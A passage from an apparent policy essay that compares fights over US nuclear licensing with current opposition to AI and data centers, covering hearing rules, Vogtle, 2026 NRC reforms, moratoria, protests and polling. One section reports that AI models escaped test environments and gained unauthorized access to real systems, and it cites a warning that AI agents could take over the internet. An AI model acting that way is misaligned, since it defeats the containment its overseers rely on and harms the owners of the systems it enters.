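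But utilities don't bear the cost of the deaths their smoke causes, so they would have compared only the prices. This partly defends the movement, since many reactors would have gone unbuilt even without protest. However, the price of a reactor included the cost of regulation, which opponents had pushed to make stricter. AI Impacts gets a cheap reactor by assuming that the United States could build at South Korean costs, a quarter of its own. Opponents would bear more responsibility if strict rules were the only obstacle to that, but the evidence on American construction also points to poor productivity and management.

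Most of these estimates also measure the effects of something other than protest. The German government closed its reactors after an accident, and the Chernobyl paper mainly blames fossil fuel companies. Coal companies were already lobbying against federal support for reactors in the 1960s, together with miners' unions and railroads. Makarin and colleagues also repeat a claim, from a book on oil politics, that the head of the Atlantic Richfield oil company gave $200,000 to Friends of the Earth in 1970. They could not measure such gifts in general because most environmental groups don't disclose them.

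### What opponents knew

Early opponents could not have done the calculation above, so it is unfair to accuse them of knowingly trading lives for scenery. They had no figures for deaths per terawatt-hour, and few people outside climate science worried about carbon dioxide when the Clamshell Alliance marched on Seabrook. As late as 2013, Kharecha and Hansen described the number of deaths that nuclear power had prevented as largely unexplored.

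Opponents of nuclear power did know that coal was dirty, though. Benson notes that many leading environmental thinkers and organizations of the period openly preferred coal to nuclear power, at least as a "bridge fuel" until something better came along. Others wanted neither, and argued for saving electricity or for solar and wind power. If the country had followed their advice, there would have been no fossil fuel deaths to attribute to them, but much of the replacement power came from coal.

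### The price of a meltdown

The nuclear death rate is based on past accidents, and a worse one could still happen. Opponents in the 1970s had reason to worry about this, but the danger would have to be enormous to make nuclear power as deadly as coal. The worst case in the AEC's suppressed 1965 estimate was 45,000 deaths, and Rasmussen's 1974 study put the frequency of core meltdowns at one in 17,000 reactor-years. If every meltdown killed 45,000 people, a large reactor would cause about 2.6 deaths a year at that frequency, or 0.3 per terawatt-hour, a tenth of the rate for gas. If meltdowns were ten times as frequent, nuclear power would be about as deadly as gas and still much safer than coal. The meltdown at Three Mile Island came nowhere near 45,000 deaths.

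Nuclear accidents do damage beyond the deaths they cause. Chernobyl contaminated about 3,110 square kilometers badly enough to require evacuation, according to Scientific American. The response and cleanup cost an estimated $68 billion, and in 1991 Belarus was spending 22 percent of its national budget on the consequences. No American reactor has the Soviet design, but people who live near a plant can reasonably fear losing their homes in an accident they survive. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated the monetary cost of accident risk and found it small compared with the cost of deaths from coal. Opponents could reject that estimate because a nuclear disaster concentrates its losses in one region, while deaths from coal smoke are spread across the country and nobody can identify the victims.

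## Nuclear power's return and the changed hearing rules, 1992–2026

On April 18, 1989, the NRC published new rules for licensing nuclear plants. The last big plant fight, over Seabrook, was still going on, and the finished reactor was waiting for its full-power license. The new rules removed most of the second hearing, which opponents could demand once a plant was built and which had been their best legal opportunity. A federal appeals court upheld the rules in July 1992, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nuclear Info. Resource Serv. v. NRC* (1992), and Congress wrote them into law later that year.

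### One license instead of two

The NRC's *Proposed Procedures for Conducting Hearings on Whether Acceptance Criteria in Combined Licenses* (2014) describes the new system, which replaced the separate construction permit and operating license with one approval. A combined license settles the safety and environmental questions about both building and running a plant before construction begins. An applicant can shorten the case further by choosing a site or a standard design that the NRC has already approved. Rowden had wanted a similar arrangement in 1978.

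The second hearing now covers only whether the plant meets a checklist in its combined license. The checklist lists tests and the standard for each, and the operator can't load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant has met them all. At least 180 days before the planned fuel loading, the agency publishes a notice, and people whose interests are affected have 60 days to ask for a hearing. Their request must show that the plant has failed or will fail a particular item, and that the failure would endanger the public. They can't argue that the checklist is too weak or raise environmental issues.

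This took away the leverage opponents had at Shoreham and Seabrook, where finished plants sat idle while interest accumulated. Disputes about evacuation would now mostly come before anyone had poured concrete. That is fairer to the company and in one way better for opponents, because changes are still cheap at that point. But some defects arise only after the hearing. An outsider who suspected an error like the mirrored drawings at Diablo Canyon would have to prove it within 60 days, largely from the company's own summaries.

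In 2020 Nuclear Watch South, a Georgia group without a lawyer, tried to get a hearing on a new reactor at Plant Vogtle. It argued that the company's notices about the concrete walls around the reactor lacked the detail needed to judge them. In its *Memorandum and Order* (2020), the NRC refused, partly because the group had not first asked the company for the missing information and had not identified the safety consequences of any failure. The group also wanted the test reports, but the commissioners answered that companies keep those at the site for inspectors and don't have to submit them. They added that an objection to the testing methods should have come earlier, when the NRC was approving the design and the license.

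### Hearings without cross-examination

In 2004 the NRC also changed the first hearing. Until then, reactor cases ran much like trials, and some lasted as long as seven years. Opponents in most reactor cases lost the right to take depositions and send written questions, and each side instead had to hand over relevant documents and expert reports. The judges now question the witnesses. The parties can suggest questions, but they need permission to cross-examine.

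In *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004), the NRC argued that the law had never required trials. The AEC had chosen them in the 1950s, partly to build public confidence and perhaps also to show that its promotion of reactors was not influencing its safety decisions. Public interest groups, supported by five state attorneys general, sued and lost in the First Circuit in *Citizens Awareness Network, Inc. v. United States of America* (2004). Public Citizen, one of the groups that sued, notes that the court left room for a later challenge if the NRC applied the rules unfairly.

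The loss mattered because cross-examination had produced the most damaging testimony of the emergency cooling hearings. Lauben raised his hand and Rittenhouse read out his 28 names because lawyers kept pressing them. A judge could ask the same questions but has less reason to look for dissenters on the staff.

Getting admitted to a hearing became more important in June 2025, when the Supreme Court ruled six to three that only parties to an NRC licensing case can challenge the license in court. The case concerned a nuclear waste storage site, and the NRC had rejected some of the challengers' requests to be admitted, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue*. A group that is refused admission can still appeal the refusal, but it can't challenge the license itself.

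### Vogtle

If intervenors had been the main reason plants were late and expensive, the new system should have produced cheaper ones. The best test is at Vogtle, where Georgia Power and its partners added two reactors to a plant from the 1980s. Construction began in 2009, and the NRC issued the combined license in February 2012. The owners expected to spend $14 billion and start the first reactor in 2016, according to the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency. The first reactor entered service in July 2023 and the second in 2024. WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia* gives the Associated Press's estimate of the cost as $31 billion, or nearly $35 billion including the money Westinghouse paid to get out of the construction contract.

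Vogtle's final bill was therefore about two and a half times the estimate, an overrun of about 150 percent. Plants begun after 1970 overran by 241 percent on average, though the two figures may not count interest in the same way. The Atlanta newspaper AJC mentions problems with construction quality. Opposition can hardly explain the delay, because the NRC turned down Nuclear Watch South's petition and the reactor still entered service two years and eight months after the company had planned to load fuel, far longer than start-up tests take. The owners of two reactors of the same design at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017.

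Regulation may still have contributed to Vogtle's delays and overruns. The builders had to meet the NRC's standards and redo work that failed them, and nobody has measured how much time or money this added. Supporters of nuclear power also say that American companies had forgotten how to build reactors, and that the movement helped cause the long gap in construction. There is some truth to this, but the gap began with the collapse in orders in 1974 and 1975, which the movement did little to cause. Vogtle is strong evidence, though, that a reactor can run years late and billions over budget without a contested operating license hearing.

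### Public opinion recovers

Public support for nuclear power grew over the same period. About 60 percent of Americans opposed building more plants in 1985, and 78 percent did just after Chernobyl. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 59 percent favored more plants, up from 43 percent in 2020. Gallup, which asks more broadly whether people favor using nuclear energy for electricity, found 61 percent in favor in March 2025, one point below its record. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, still cited growing public support in summer 2026.

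Gallup's lowest figure, 44 percent, came in 2016, when natural gas was cheap and no American plant had had a serious accident for decades. That fits Bisconti's view that people support nuclear power when they think the country needs the electricity, and it suggests the present majority could shrink if the need seemed to pass. National polls are also weak evidence of how people feel about a reactor near their own homes.

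### New deadlines and new rules

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in July 2024 with support from both parties. The act directed the NRC to regulate without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power or its benefits to society. In May 2025 President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, which ordered a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations. The table lists the main measures. The National Law Review's *NRC’s Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026) explains the environmental rule, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) explains the mandatory hearings rule.

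| Date | Measure | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | ADVANCE Act | Decision within 25 months, hearings included, for some reactors of approved design at existing sites |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14300 | Decision within 18 months on a new reactor and 12 on extending an old one |
| March 2026 | Optional licensing route for advanced reactors | Applicants rely more on risk calculations and less on fixed requirements |
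| May 2026 | Mandatory hearings | NRC need not make specific environmental findings in hearings that nobody has contested |
| May 2026 | Environmental reviews | Standard answers to 100 of 119 issues for plants that fit set assumptions |
| October 2026 | Test data | Applicants can reuse results from Energy and Defense Department reactors |
| November 2026 | Contested hearings | Fixed deadlines and earlier starts |

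The last of these affects intervenors most. For cases announced from December 3, 2026, a hearing starts as soon as practicable after the judges accept an objection, instead of waiting until the NRC's staff has finished its review. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC expects to finish most cases in 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six. Objections that arrive after a set date must meet the much stricter test for reopening a closed record. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026), the NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, said that a contested hearing "will never be the long pole in the tent", meaning the step that determines how long the whole process takes.

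The agency kept its independent licensing boards and the existing standard for admitting an objection. After public comments, it also dropped a plan to limit representation by people who aren't lawyers. That plan would have hurt groups like Mothers for Peace, whose members argued their own case for years. But starting early means opponents must argue before the staff completes its findings. In the 1970s, such findings and the staff's own doubts were often opponents' best material.

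The law firm Orrick argues for faster hearings in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), saying they have dragged on over issues with little bearing on safety. The complaint has some basis, since intervenors lost about 85 percent of their objections in Linda Cohen's sample. But the expected savings are small. The NRC estimated them at $51.7 million over five years for everyone involved in its proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026). That is about one four-hundredth of Vogtle's cost overrun. The estimate seems to leave out the value of starting a plant sooner, so the real benefit may be larger.

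The NRC has also proposed removing the principle that plants must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Intervenors had been able to hold a plant to this principle even when its releases were within the limits. In Federal News Network's *NRC seeks ‘clarity’ in revisiting decades-old radiation policies* (2026), Nieh compared the principle to a rule that drivers on a 55-mile-an-hour road must also go as slowly as reasonably achievable, and stressed that the limits would stay the same. Most plants kept far below the limits even in the 1960s, so releases might not rise much, but neighbors would have no legal complaint if they rose within the limits. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, points out that the new route for advanced reactors already leaves the phrase out.

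### The agency's independence

The executive order directs the NRC to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and to work with the White House budget office on its rules. It doesn't give the NRC the AEC's old job of promoting reactors. In 2025 Trump also removed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner who had been chairman under President Biden.

In *Huzzah for Ho*, the pro-nuclear writer Ted Nordhaus partly blames Hanson for refusing to step aside and considers Trump's later nominee, Nieh, very well qualified. But he calls the partisan turn bad news for nuclear energy. Every Democratic senator opposed the next chairman in protest, although he had worked well with both parties. A regulator whose members change with the president will have trouble persuading the president's opponents that a plant is safe.

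Critics also worry about staffing. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House wanted to cut nearly 200 more jobs. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that in November the NRC narrowed the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had warned about the Detroit reactor in 1956 and about melting cores in 1966. Short deadlines and fewer experienced reviewers together are worse than either alone, because in the 1970s the staff did more than the hearings to make utilities change their designs.

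### Three Mile Island and Diablo Canyon

The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which reopened in 1985 after years of local opposition, closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In September 2024 its owner, Constellation Energy, agreed to restart it and sell the power to Microsoft for 20 years to supply Microsoft's data centers. Constellation renamed the 835-megawatt plant the Crane Clean Energy Center, and the federal government lent $1 billion for the restart. A waiver from the agency that oversees the grid should let the plant connect in 2027 instead of 2031, according to The Daily Upside's *Regulator Helps Constellation Energy Fast-Track Three Mile Island Revival*. On September 28, 2026, World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* reported that the NRC had found no significant environmental impact.

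Supporters want the steady, carbon-free power, and restarting an existing reactor avoids most of the cost that put Vogtle over budget. Three Mile Island is one of three closed plants that owners are bringing back (Larson, 2026, *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*). Eric Epstein, who directs the local group Three Mile Island Alert, thinks the NRC has already decided. After the agency let Constellation store new fuel at the site, he asked who would buy fuel without expecting a license (*Nuclear reactor fuel decision pushes Three Mile Island restart forward*, The National, 2026). The NRC denied that the outcome was settled. Utilities have long spent money ahead of approval, as the Public Service Company did at Seabrook, and the spending has usually helped them.

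In California, PG&E agreed with environmental groups and unions in 2016 to close Diablo Canyon when its licenses ran out in 2024 and 2025. The state had blackouts in 2020, and in 2022 the legislature voted to keep the reactors running until 2029 and 2030. Mothers for Peace, which had entered the plant's licensing case half a century earlier, challenged the exemption that let the reactors keep running while the NRC considered renewing their licenses. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 2024.

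### Whether AI is being used to weaken oversight

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues in *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* that the nuclear revival "almost exclusively" serves AI companies. It says the government is using a supposed AI race with China as a pretext for discarding safety thresholds. Nieh partly supports the first claim. Asked why the NRC was rewriting its rules, he cited urgent demand for electricity from "artificial intelligence, data centers and industrial growth".

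The history fits the charge less well. The NRC removed most of the second hearing in 1989 and the automatic right to cross-examine witnesses in 2004, long before anyone planned reactors for data centers. Diablo Canyon stayed open because California feared blackouts. AI companies have mainly added urgency and customers willing to sign long contracts, which have helped a program the industry had wanted for decades. Whether safety suffers will depend on how the NRC uses its new freedom, and nearly all the rules are too recent to judge.

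Some groups that favor reactors also want the public involved. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, in *NIA Public Comments*, supports faster hearings but wants people to keep the chance to raise concerns. Good Energy Collective, another pro-nuclear group, argues in *State of Play* (2022) that companies should ask communities for consent before choosing a site. It blames the fights of the 1970s on utilities that chose a site first and defended it afterward, as PG&E did at Bodega Bay. None of the new rules requires companies to seek consent. The first cases under the November rule will probably open within months.

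## Protests and permit fights over AI, 2023–2026

AI companies now sign contracts for nuclear power, but no American agency licenses advanced AI models after a public hearing. Opponents therefore have no license application to contest, and they can't demand a company's documents or question its engineers under oath, as intervenors could in a reactor case.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities and is hard to control. It would also pause other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set up safety standards and reviews, according to ASCII's *「AIが全人類を死なせる可能性」Anthropicの研究者から警告相次ぐ* (2026), a Japanese news report. New York State is creating an office where developers can report critical safety incidents, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large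 data centers on hold in NY* (2026), but this is much weaker than requiring a license.

Even if Congress wanted licensing hearings for AI, it would find them hard to design because the technology changes so quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a full day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If AI licensing took two to three years, as reactor construction permits did in the early 1970s, the board would be ruling on models that their makers had already replaced.

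### Inside work

Inside tactics in the AI debate consist of lawmaking, testing models and advising AI companies. Many people who worry about AI's dangers work on safety at the companies, and others work in government or at think tanks, according to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

Advocates have had some success. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included transparency requirements for AI. The British government set up an institute that hired technical staff from leading companies to evaluate models, and other countries copied it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 took up advocates' demands for red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. But President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its act. The reactor rules that intervenors helped bring about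 were formal regulations, which a new president could not rescind by executive order.

The other weakness is that outside evaluators of an AI model see mostly what a private company agrees to show them, whereas intervenors could threaten to sue the AEC for its internal papers. Some critics worry that companies use the safety advocates they employ as cover while building ever more powerful models. In August 2025 AI investors and executives also launched Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favor AI.

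### Data center permits

The closest equivalent to a reactor hearing is the permit process for a data center, a building full of the computers that companies use to train and run AI models. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, writes in Truthout that every data center needs a planning application, a zoning decision, a water permit and elected officials willing to approve it. Each gives opponents something to organize around.

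A zoning board can consider a data center's noise, water and land use, but it has no power to decide whether a model is too dangerous to build, so someone who fears superintelligence has to object on grounds such as water use. Opponents at Bodega Bay had the opposite problem, because the AEC would not consider the scenery they wanted to save.

Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks these disputes, reports in *Q1 2026* (2026) that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion from January through March. The table adds the 2025 total from TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026), earlier counts of opposition groups from Fortune (2026), and second-quarter figures from Uko's *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (2026).

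| Period | Projects | Value | Opposition groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | not given | $156 billion | 396 |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | 833 |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

The number of groups more than doubled in three months and then hardly changed. The value of the affected projects fell by about half, but the first quarter's figure includes delayed projects and the second quarter's may not, so it isn't clear that opponents were less successful.

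These totals probably overstate what opponents achieved. Data Center Watch sells its detailed reports, and dramatic numbers help sales. A delayed project may still open, and local opposition is rarely the only reason a project fails, as the canceled reactors showed. A developer can also move to another site, as the utility at Newbold Island did. Above all, utilities gave up on reactors when demand for electricity slowed, while Uko reports that investment in data centers is still rising.

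Still, local governments do refuse data centers, whereas the NRC had not refused any reactor a license by 1982. Developers are now suing over these refusals, and TechRadar reports that they have already won some cases.

Some cities have temporarily stopped all new data center projects. Activists in Seattle began holding public discussions about data centers in the fall of 2025, before anyone had announced a large one there. The following April, residents learned that four companies wanted permits for at least five (Engelfried 2026, *The data center backlash that's uniting America*). Residents generated more than 96,000 emails to the city council, and Seattle became the largest American city with a moratorium. The early discussions probably helped, since the groups were already in place when the news broke.

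Many of the organizers came from the climate movement. Saul Levin, who directed campaigns for the Green New Deal Network, had started a group chat for opponents of data centers before the coalition closed at the end of 2025. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) describes how these local fights energized climate groups after setbacks in Washington. The Clamshell Alliance similarly drew on the antiwar and civil rights movements.

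### The New York moratorium

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed the first statewide moratorium on large data centers. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026), her executive order stops the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits for any data center able to use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until the state finishes a general study of how the industry affects the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

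The order is narrower than a full moratorium. It doesn't affect local permits or developers whose state applications were already complete, according to MeriTalk's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*. Data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research are exempt. The Associated Press, in WTOP News' *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026), reports that New York had not attracted the largest data centers. The order probably matters more as an example to other states than for the data centers it stops.

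On June 4 the legislature had passed a broader one-year moratorium, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill covered data centers of 20 megawatts and up. Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul signs executive order imposing one year moratorium* (2026) predicted that Hochul would veto it, and her office said it was complex and needed more work.

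Elsewhere governors and legislators have been more cautious. Data Center Watch counted moratorium proposals in 14 states in early 2026. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat like Hochul, vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had struggled since its mill closed.

The pause in New York resembles the licensing standstill that followed the Calvert Cliffs ruling and ended once the AEC had adapted its reviews. New York may likewise resume issuing permits when its study is finished.

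### A data center or a nuclear plant

Opponents of data centers start with more public support than opponents of reactors have. In a March 2026 survey reported in Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area and 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant. Gallup worded the two questions alike, so the comparison is fair. Forty-eight percent were strongly opposed to a data center, compared with 34 percent for a nuclear plant (Gallup 2026, data tables).

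Opposition to a nuclear plant has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup first asked in 2001. Even in the week after the Three Mile Island accident, 56 percent of people in another poll disapproved of a plant in their community, so a local data center is now less popular than a local reactor was then.

Few opponents of data centers gave AI itself as the reason. In a follow-up survey, half of the opponents mentioned the use of water, energy or other resources. About a fifth mentioned traffic, crowding or other harm to local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher electric bills. Most of the remaining answers were about AI. Majority opposition to data centers is therefore weak evidence that most people oppose advanced AI.

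### The protest groups

The largest protests have been about data centers. On July 18, 2026, Humans First, a group co-founded by Amy Kremer, a former leader of the conservative Tea Party movement, coordinated demonstrations around the country. The organizers had planned at least 125, including 16 in Texas, according to The Straits Times' *US data centre protests go national as backlash grows* (2026), and Uko counts 142 in 42 states. The number of sites is weak evidence of how many people came.

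Kremer and some other organizers oppose moratoriums like New York's. They want developers to be open about their plans, after officials in many towns signed agreements with developers to keep the details secret. They also want developers to protect water and health, create union jobs and answer for broken promises. These demands are closer to the bargain that intervenors struck at Palisades than to the Clamshell Alliance's opposition to all nuclear plants.

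PauseAI wants a halt to the development of more powerful AI and forbids its members to break the law in its name. Stop AI campaigns against superintelligence. Both have drawn far smaller crowds. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, has said that its protests are often very small because people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting." In March 2026, a protest called Stop the AI Race, where Elmore spoke, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's San Francisco office, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. One demand was that company heads commit to a pause if everyone else did too.

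In 2025 a handful of activists tried to make themselves harder to ignore by going on hunger strike in the Bay Area, Britain and India. Michaël Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London office and later organized the San Francisco protest, told Transformer that a one-day demonstration puts no pressure on a company. Nobody has yet attempted anything like the Seabrook occupation of 1977.

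An experiment by Social Change Lab helps explain why the crowds differ. Its researchers showed 3,467 people 11 arguments about AI, from job losses to surveillance to human extinction, and asked whether they would act. The environmental argument made people most willing to act, and the extinction argument ranked last. Anger was more strongly associated with willingness to act than fear was. The experiment measured what people said they would do, not what they did, but the result is consistent with the turnout.

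Violence has been a problem for the groups even though they reject it. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a person described as a senior member of Stop AI allegedly made a threat. In April 2026 an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack, and both groups had condemned violence after the earlier threat. Joining an open online forum requires nothing like the training that the Clamshell Alliance required of its occupiers.

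### September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had escaped testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (Times of Israel, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon wanted the companies to coordinate and suggested that stopping a race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (Nairametrics, 2026).

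Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Joe Benton, who had recently left the company's safety staff, published a similar warning. More than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the government (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026).

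The three engineers who resigned from General Electric in 1976 also took their doubts to the public. The AEC's dissenters could also voice theirs under oath, when intervenors questioned them. Coxon said that senior people at the AI companies were more afraid in private than they admitted in public, but no lawyer could call them as witnesses to check this.

On September 12 Amodei argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI was beginning to speed up its own development and that progress could outrun the ability to control it. He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He said an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it for safety work. He asked for slower progress and said explicitly that companies would not have to stop training models, according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO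 Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*.

Amodei's plan has three parts. Leading companies would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees. The U.S. government would waive antitrust law where necessary so that companies could agree on safety standards. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, so that Chinese companies did not speed up while American ones slowed down. Anthropic committed to the first part at once, promising the evaluators desks, badges and laptops, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Altman promised the same for OpenAI in a post quoted in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right."

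Nuclear executives never did anything comparable. The evaluators would be a real gain because they could look for problems that nobody outside had thought to ask about. But they would be there at the company's invitation, whereas the NRC's resident inspectors work for the government. The other two parts depend on governments that have not agreed to anything.

Allies of the Trump administration and the industry suggested that nonprofit groups had arranged Coxon's exit to win regulation. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal, whose report appeared in the Hindustan Times, that he had consulted others who had left AI companies but had made the decision himself. The Journal called the belief that AI will wipe out humanity a fringe view among industry experts. An investor who spoke to about a dozen chief executives that week found that none took the danger seriously.

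### Polls before and after

The warnings reached people who had paid little attention to the subject. Views of Wikipedia's page on the risk of extinction from AI rose more than tenfold to a record. Opinion moved less, at least in the one poll with a close comparison. In the four days to September 20, Reuters and Ipsos found that 39 percent of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That was the highest share since they began asking the question in March, but a three-point rise in a survey of 1,277 people could be due to chance. By comparison, Harris found that opposition to new reactors rose by 11 points after Three Mile Island.

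One reason may be that many people were already worried. The June Reuters/Ipsos poll found that only 14 percent would support an AI data center in their community. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that concern is rising quickly and differs by party, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks very serious.

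Public support for restraining AI depends on the question asked, as it did with reactors. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent said slowing AI development would be good and 13 percent said it would be bad. In a Politico poll taken on September 13–15, 48 percent favored a pause and 31 percent wanted development to continue, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Independent safety standards for AI companies were far more popular than slowing or pausing development, with 86 percent support in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

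Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that 63 percent of respondents in the same Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17 percent thought it almost certain, but 58 percent of Harris voters wanted a pause, compared with 44 percent of Trump voters. Trump rejected Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, saying that the United States should lead the AI race.

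## What people in the AI debate conclude from the nuclear case

People who want AI to advance quickly cite the campaign against nuclear power as a warning, and people who want to slow AI down cite it as a precedent. The American record only partly supports the assumption, shared by many on both sides, that protesters or one accident stopped the reactors. This weakens several of the lessons they draw.

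### Fear and the missing reactors

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) wrote that oil companies worked for years to make people afraid of nuclear energy. He says this fear stifled nuclear power, and that polluted air then caused "millions of premature deaths". Ng doesn't want exaggerated worries about AI to do similar harm. He offers no evidence for his claim about oil companies.

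There is little evidence that fossil fuel money drove the opposition to nuclear power. The only gift anyone names is Atlantic Richfield's 1970 donation to Friends of the Earth. By then opponents had already defeated the plants at Bodega Bay and Ravenswood, where the leaflets were about Hiroshima. Makarin and colleagues found signs that fossil fuel money influenced Congress and newspapers, but their evidence comes from after Chernobyl, long after American utilities had stopped ordering reactors. The most damaging technical testimony of the 1970s came from the Atomic Energy Commission's own laboratories. AI Impacts traces public fear of nuclear power to its link with nuclear weapons, an outsized dread of radioactivity, and accidents, which dominate the news in a way that steady air pollution doesn't. Oil and coal companies probably took advantage of the fear in places, but they don't seem to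 have created it.

Ng is right that coal killed people whom nuclear power would have saved, but "millions" is harder to defend for the United States. Even if utilities had finished every reactor they canceled after 1978, the plants would have prevented at most about 14,000 deaths a year, so reaching one million would take about seventy years. Ng may have meant the whole world, where the total could be far larger, but that would require fear to be the reason for nearly every reactor that any country didn't build.

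He also complains that campaigners survey the public to find whichever message turns people against AI. But people can adopt a true argument for tactical reasons. In a similar case at Bodega Bay, residents who cared about scenery argued about earthquakes and turned out to have a good case.

*The Anti-Nuclear Playbook Comes for Data Centers* (Welborn, 2026) reprints part of an essay in which Duggan Flanakin says the "minor incident" at Three Mile Island led to the cancellation of 67 planned plants. Federal figures show 68 cancellations from 1979 through 1990, so Flanakin appears to blame the accident for almost all of them, although new orders had collapsed four years before it. Flanakin adds that small reactors could already be powering data centers if fearmongering had not stopped the Integral Fast Reactor research program in 1994. That is possible, but getting from a research program to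 a cheap power station takes a lot of work. The first new reactor at Vogtle, a much more familiar type, still opened seven years late.

James Pethokoukis, who writes in favor of faster economic growth, thinks the same activists now oppose nuclear power, AI and data centers together. His *The axis of US decline* (2026) also calls Three Mile Island "pretty much the final nail in the coffin" for American nuclear expansion in the last century. This is the stronger of the two claims, because "final" allows for earlier causes. As evidence about the activists, he quotes the Sierra Club's continuing opposition to nuclear energy, but he concedes that the club did not join about two hundred environmental groups in demanding a halt to new data centers. The Union of Concerned Scientists shows the opposite pattern. In 2018 it warned about the emissions from replacing reactors with gas and coal, but Common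 Dreams' *Elevating Data Center Activism for the 2028 Election* lists it among the groups helping local campaigns against data centers. Opposition to a local data center is 18 points higher than opposition to a local nuclear plant, so at least 18 percent of Americans must oppose the data center but not the plant.

Pethokoukis also presents an alternative history in which the United States built the thousand reactors that the AEC once planned. He discloses that Anthropic's model Claude wrote it after he asked for an optimistic version, so it illustrates his hopes and is not evidence of what would have happened.

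In *Don't Snuff Out the Data-Center Boom*, a 2026 newspaper column, Meigs uses the example of Germany, where the Green Party helped persuade governments to close every reactor. He admits that critics of AI have in some ways better arguments than the Greens had. A reader correctly replied that destroying something that works differs from declining to build something whose effects nobody knows. Shoreham is the only American case that resembles Germany's. Meigs also writes that the country can manage AI's risks much as the nuclear industry solved its safety problems. The industry did that under mandatory rules, with government inspectors at every site, and after an accident had melted half a core. Following that model would require much more oversight than AI companies have now.

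### Slowing a technology on purpose

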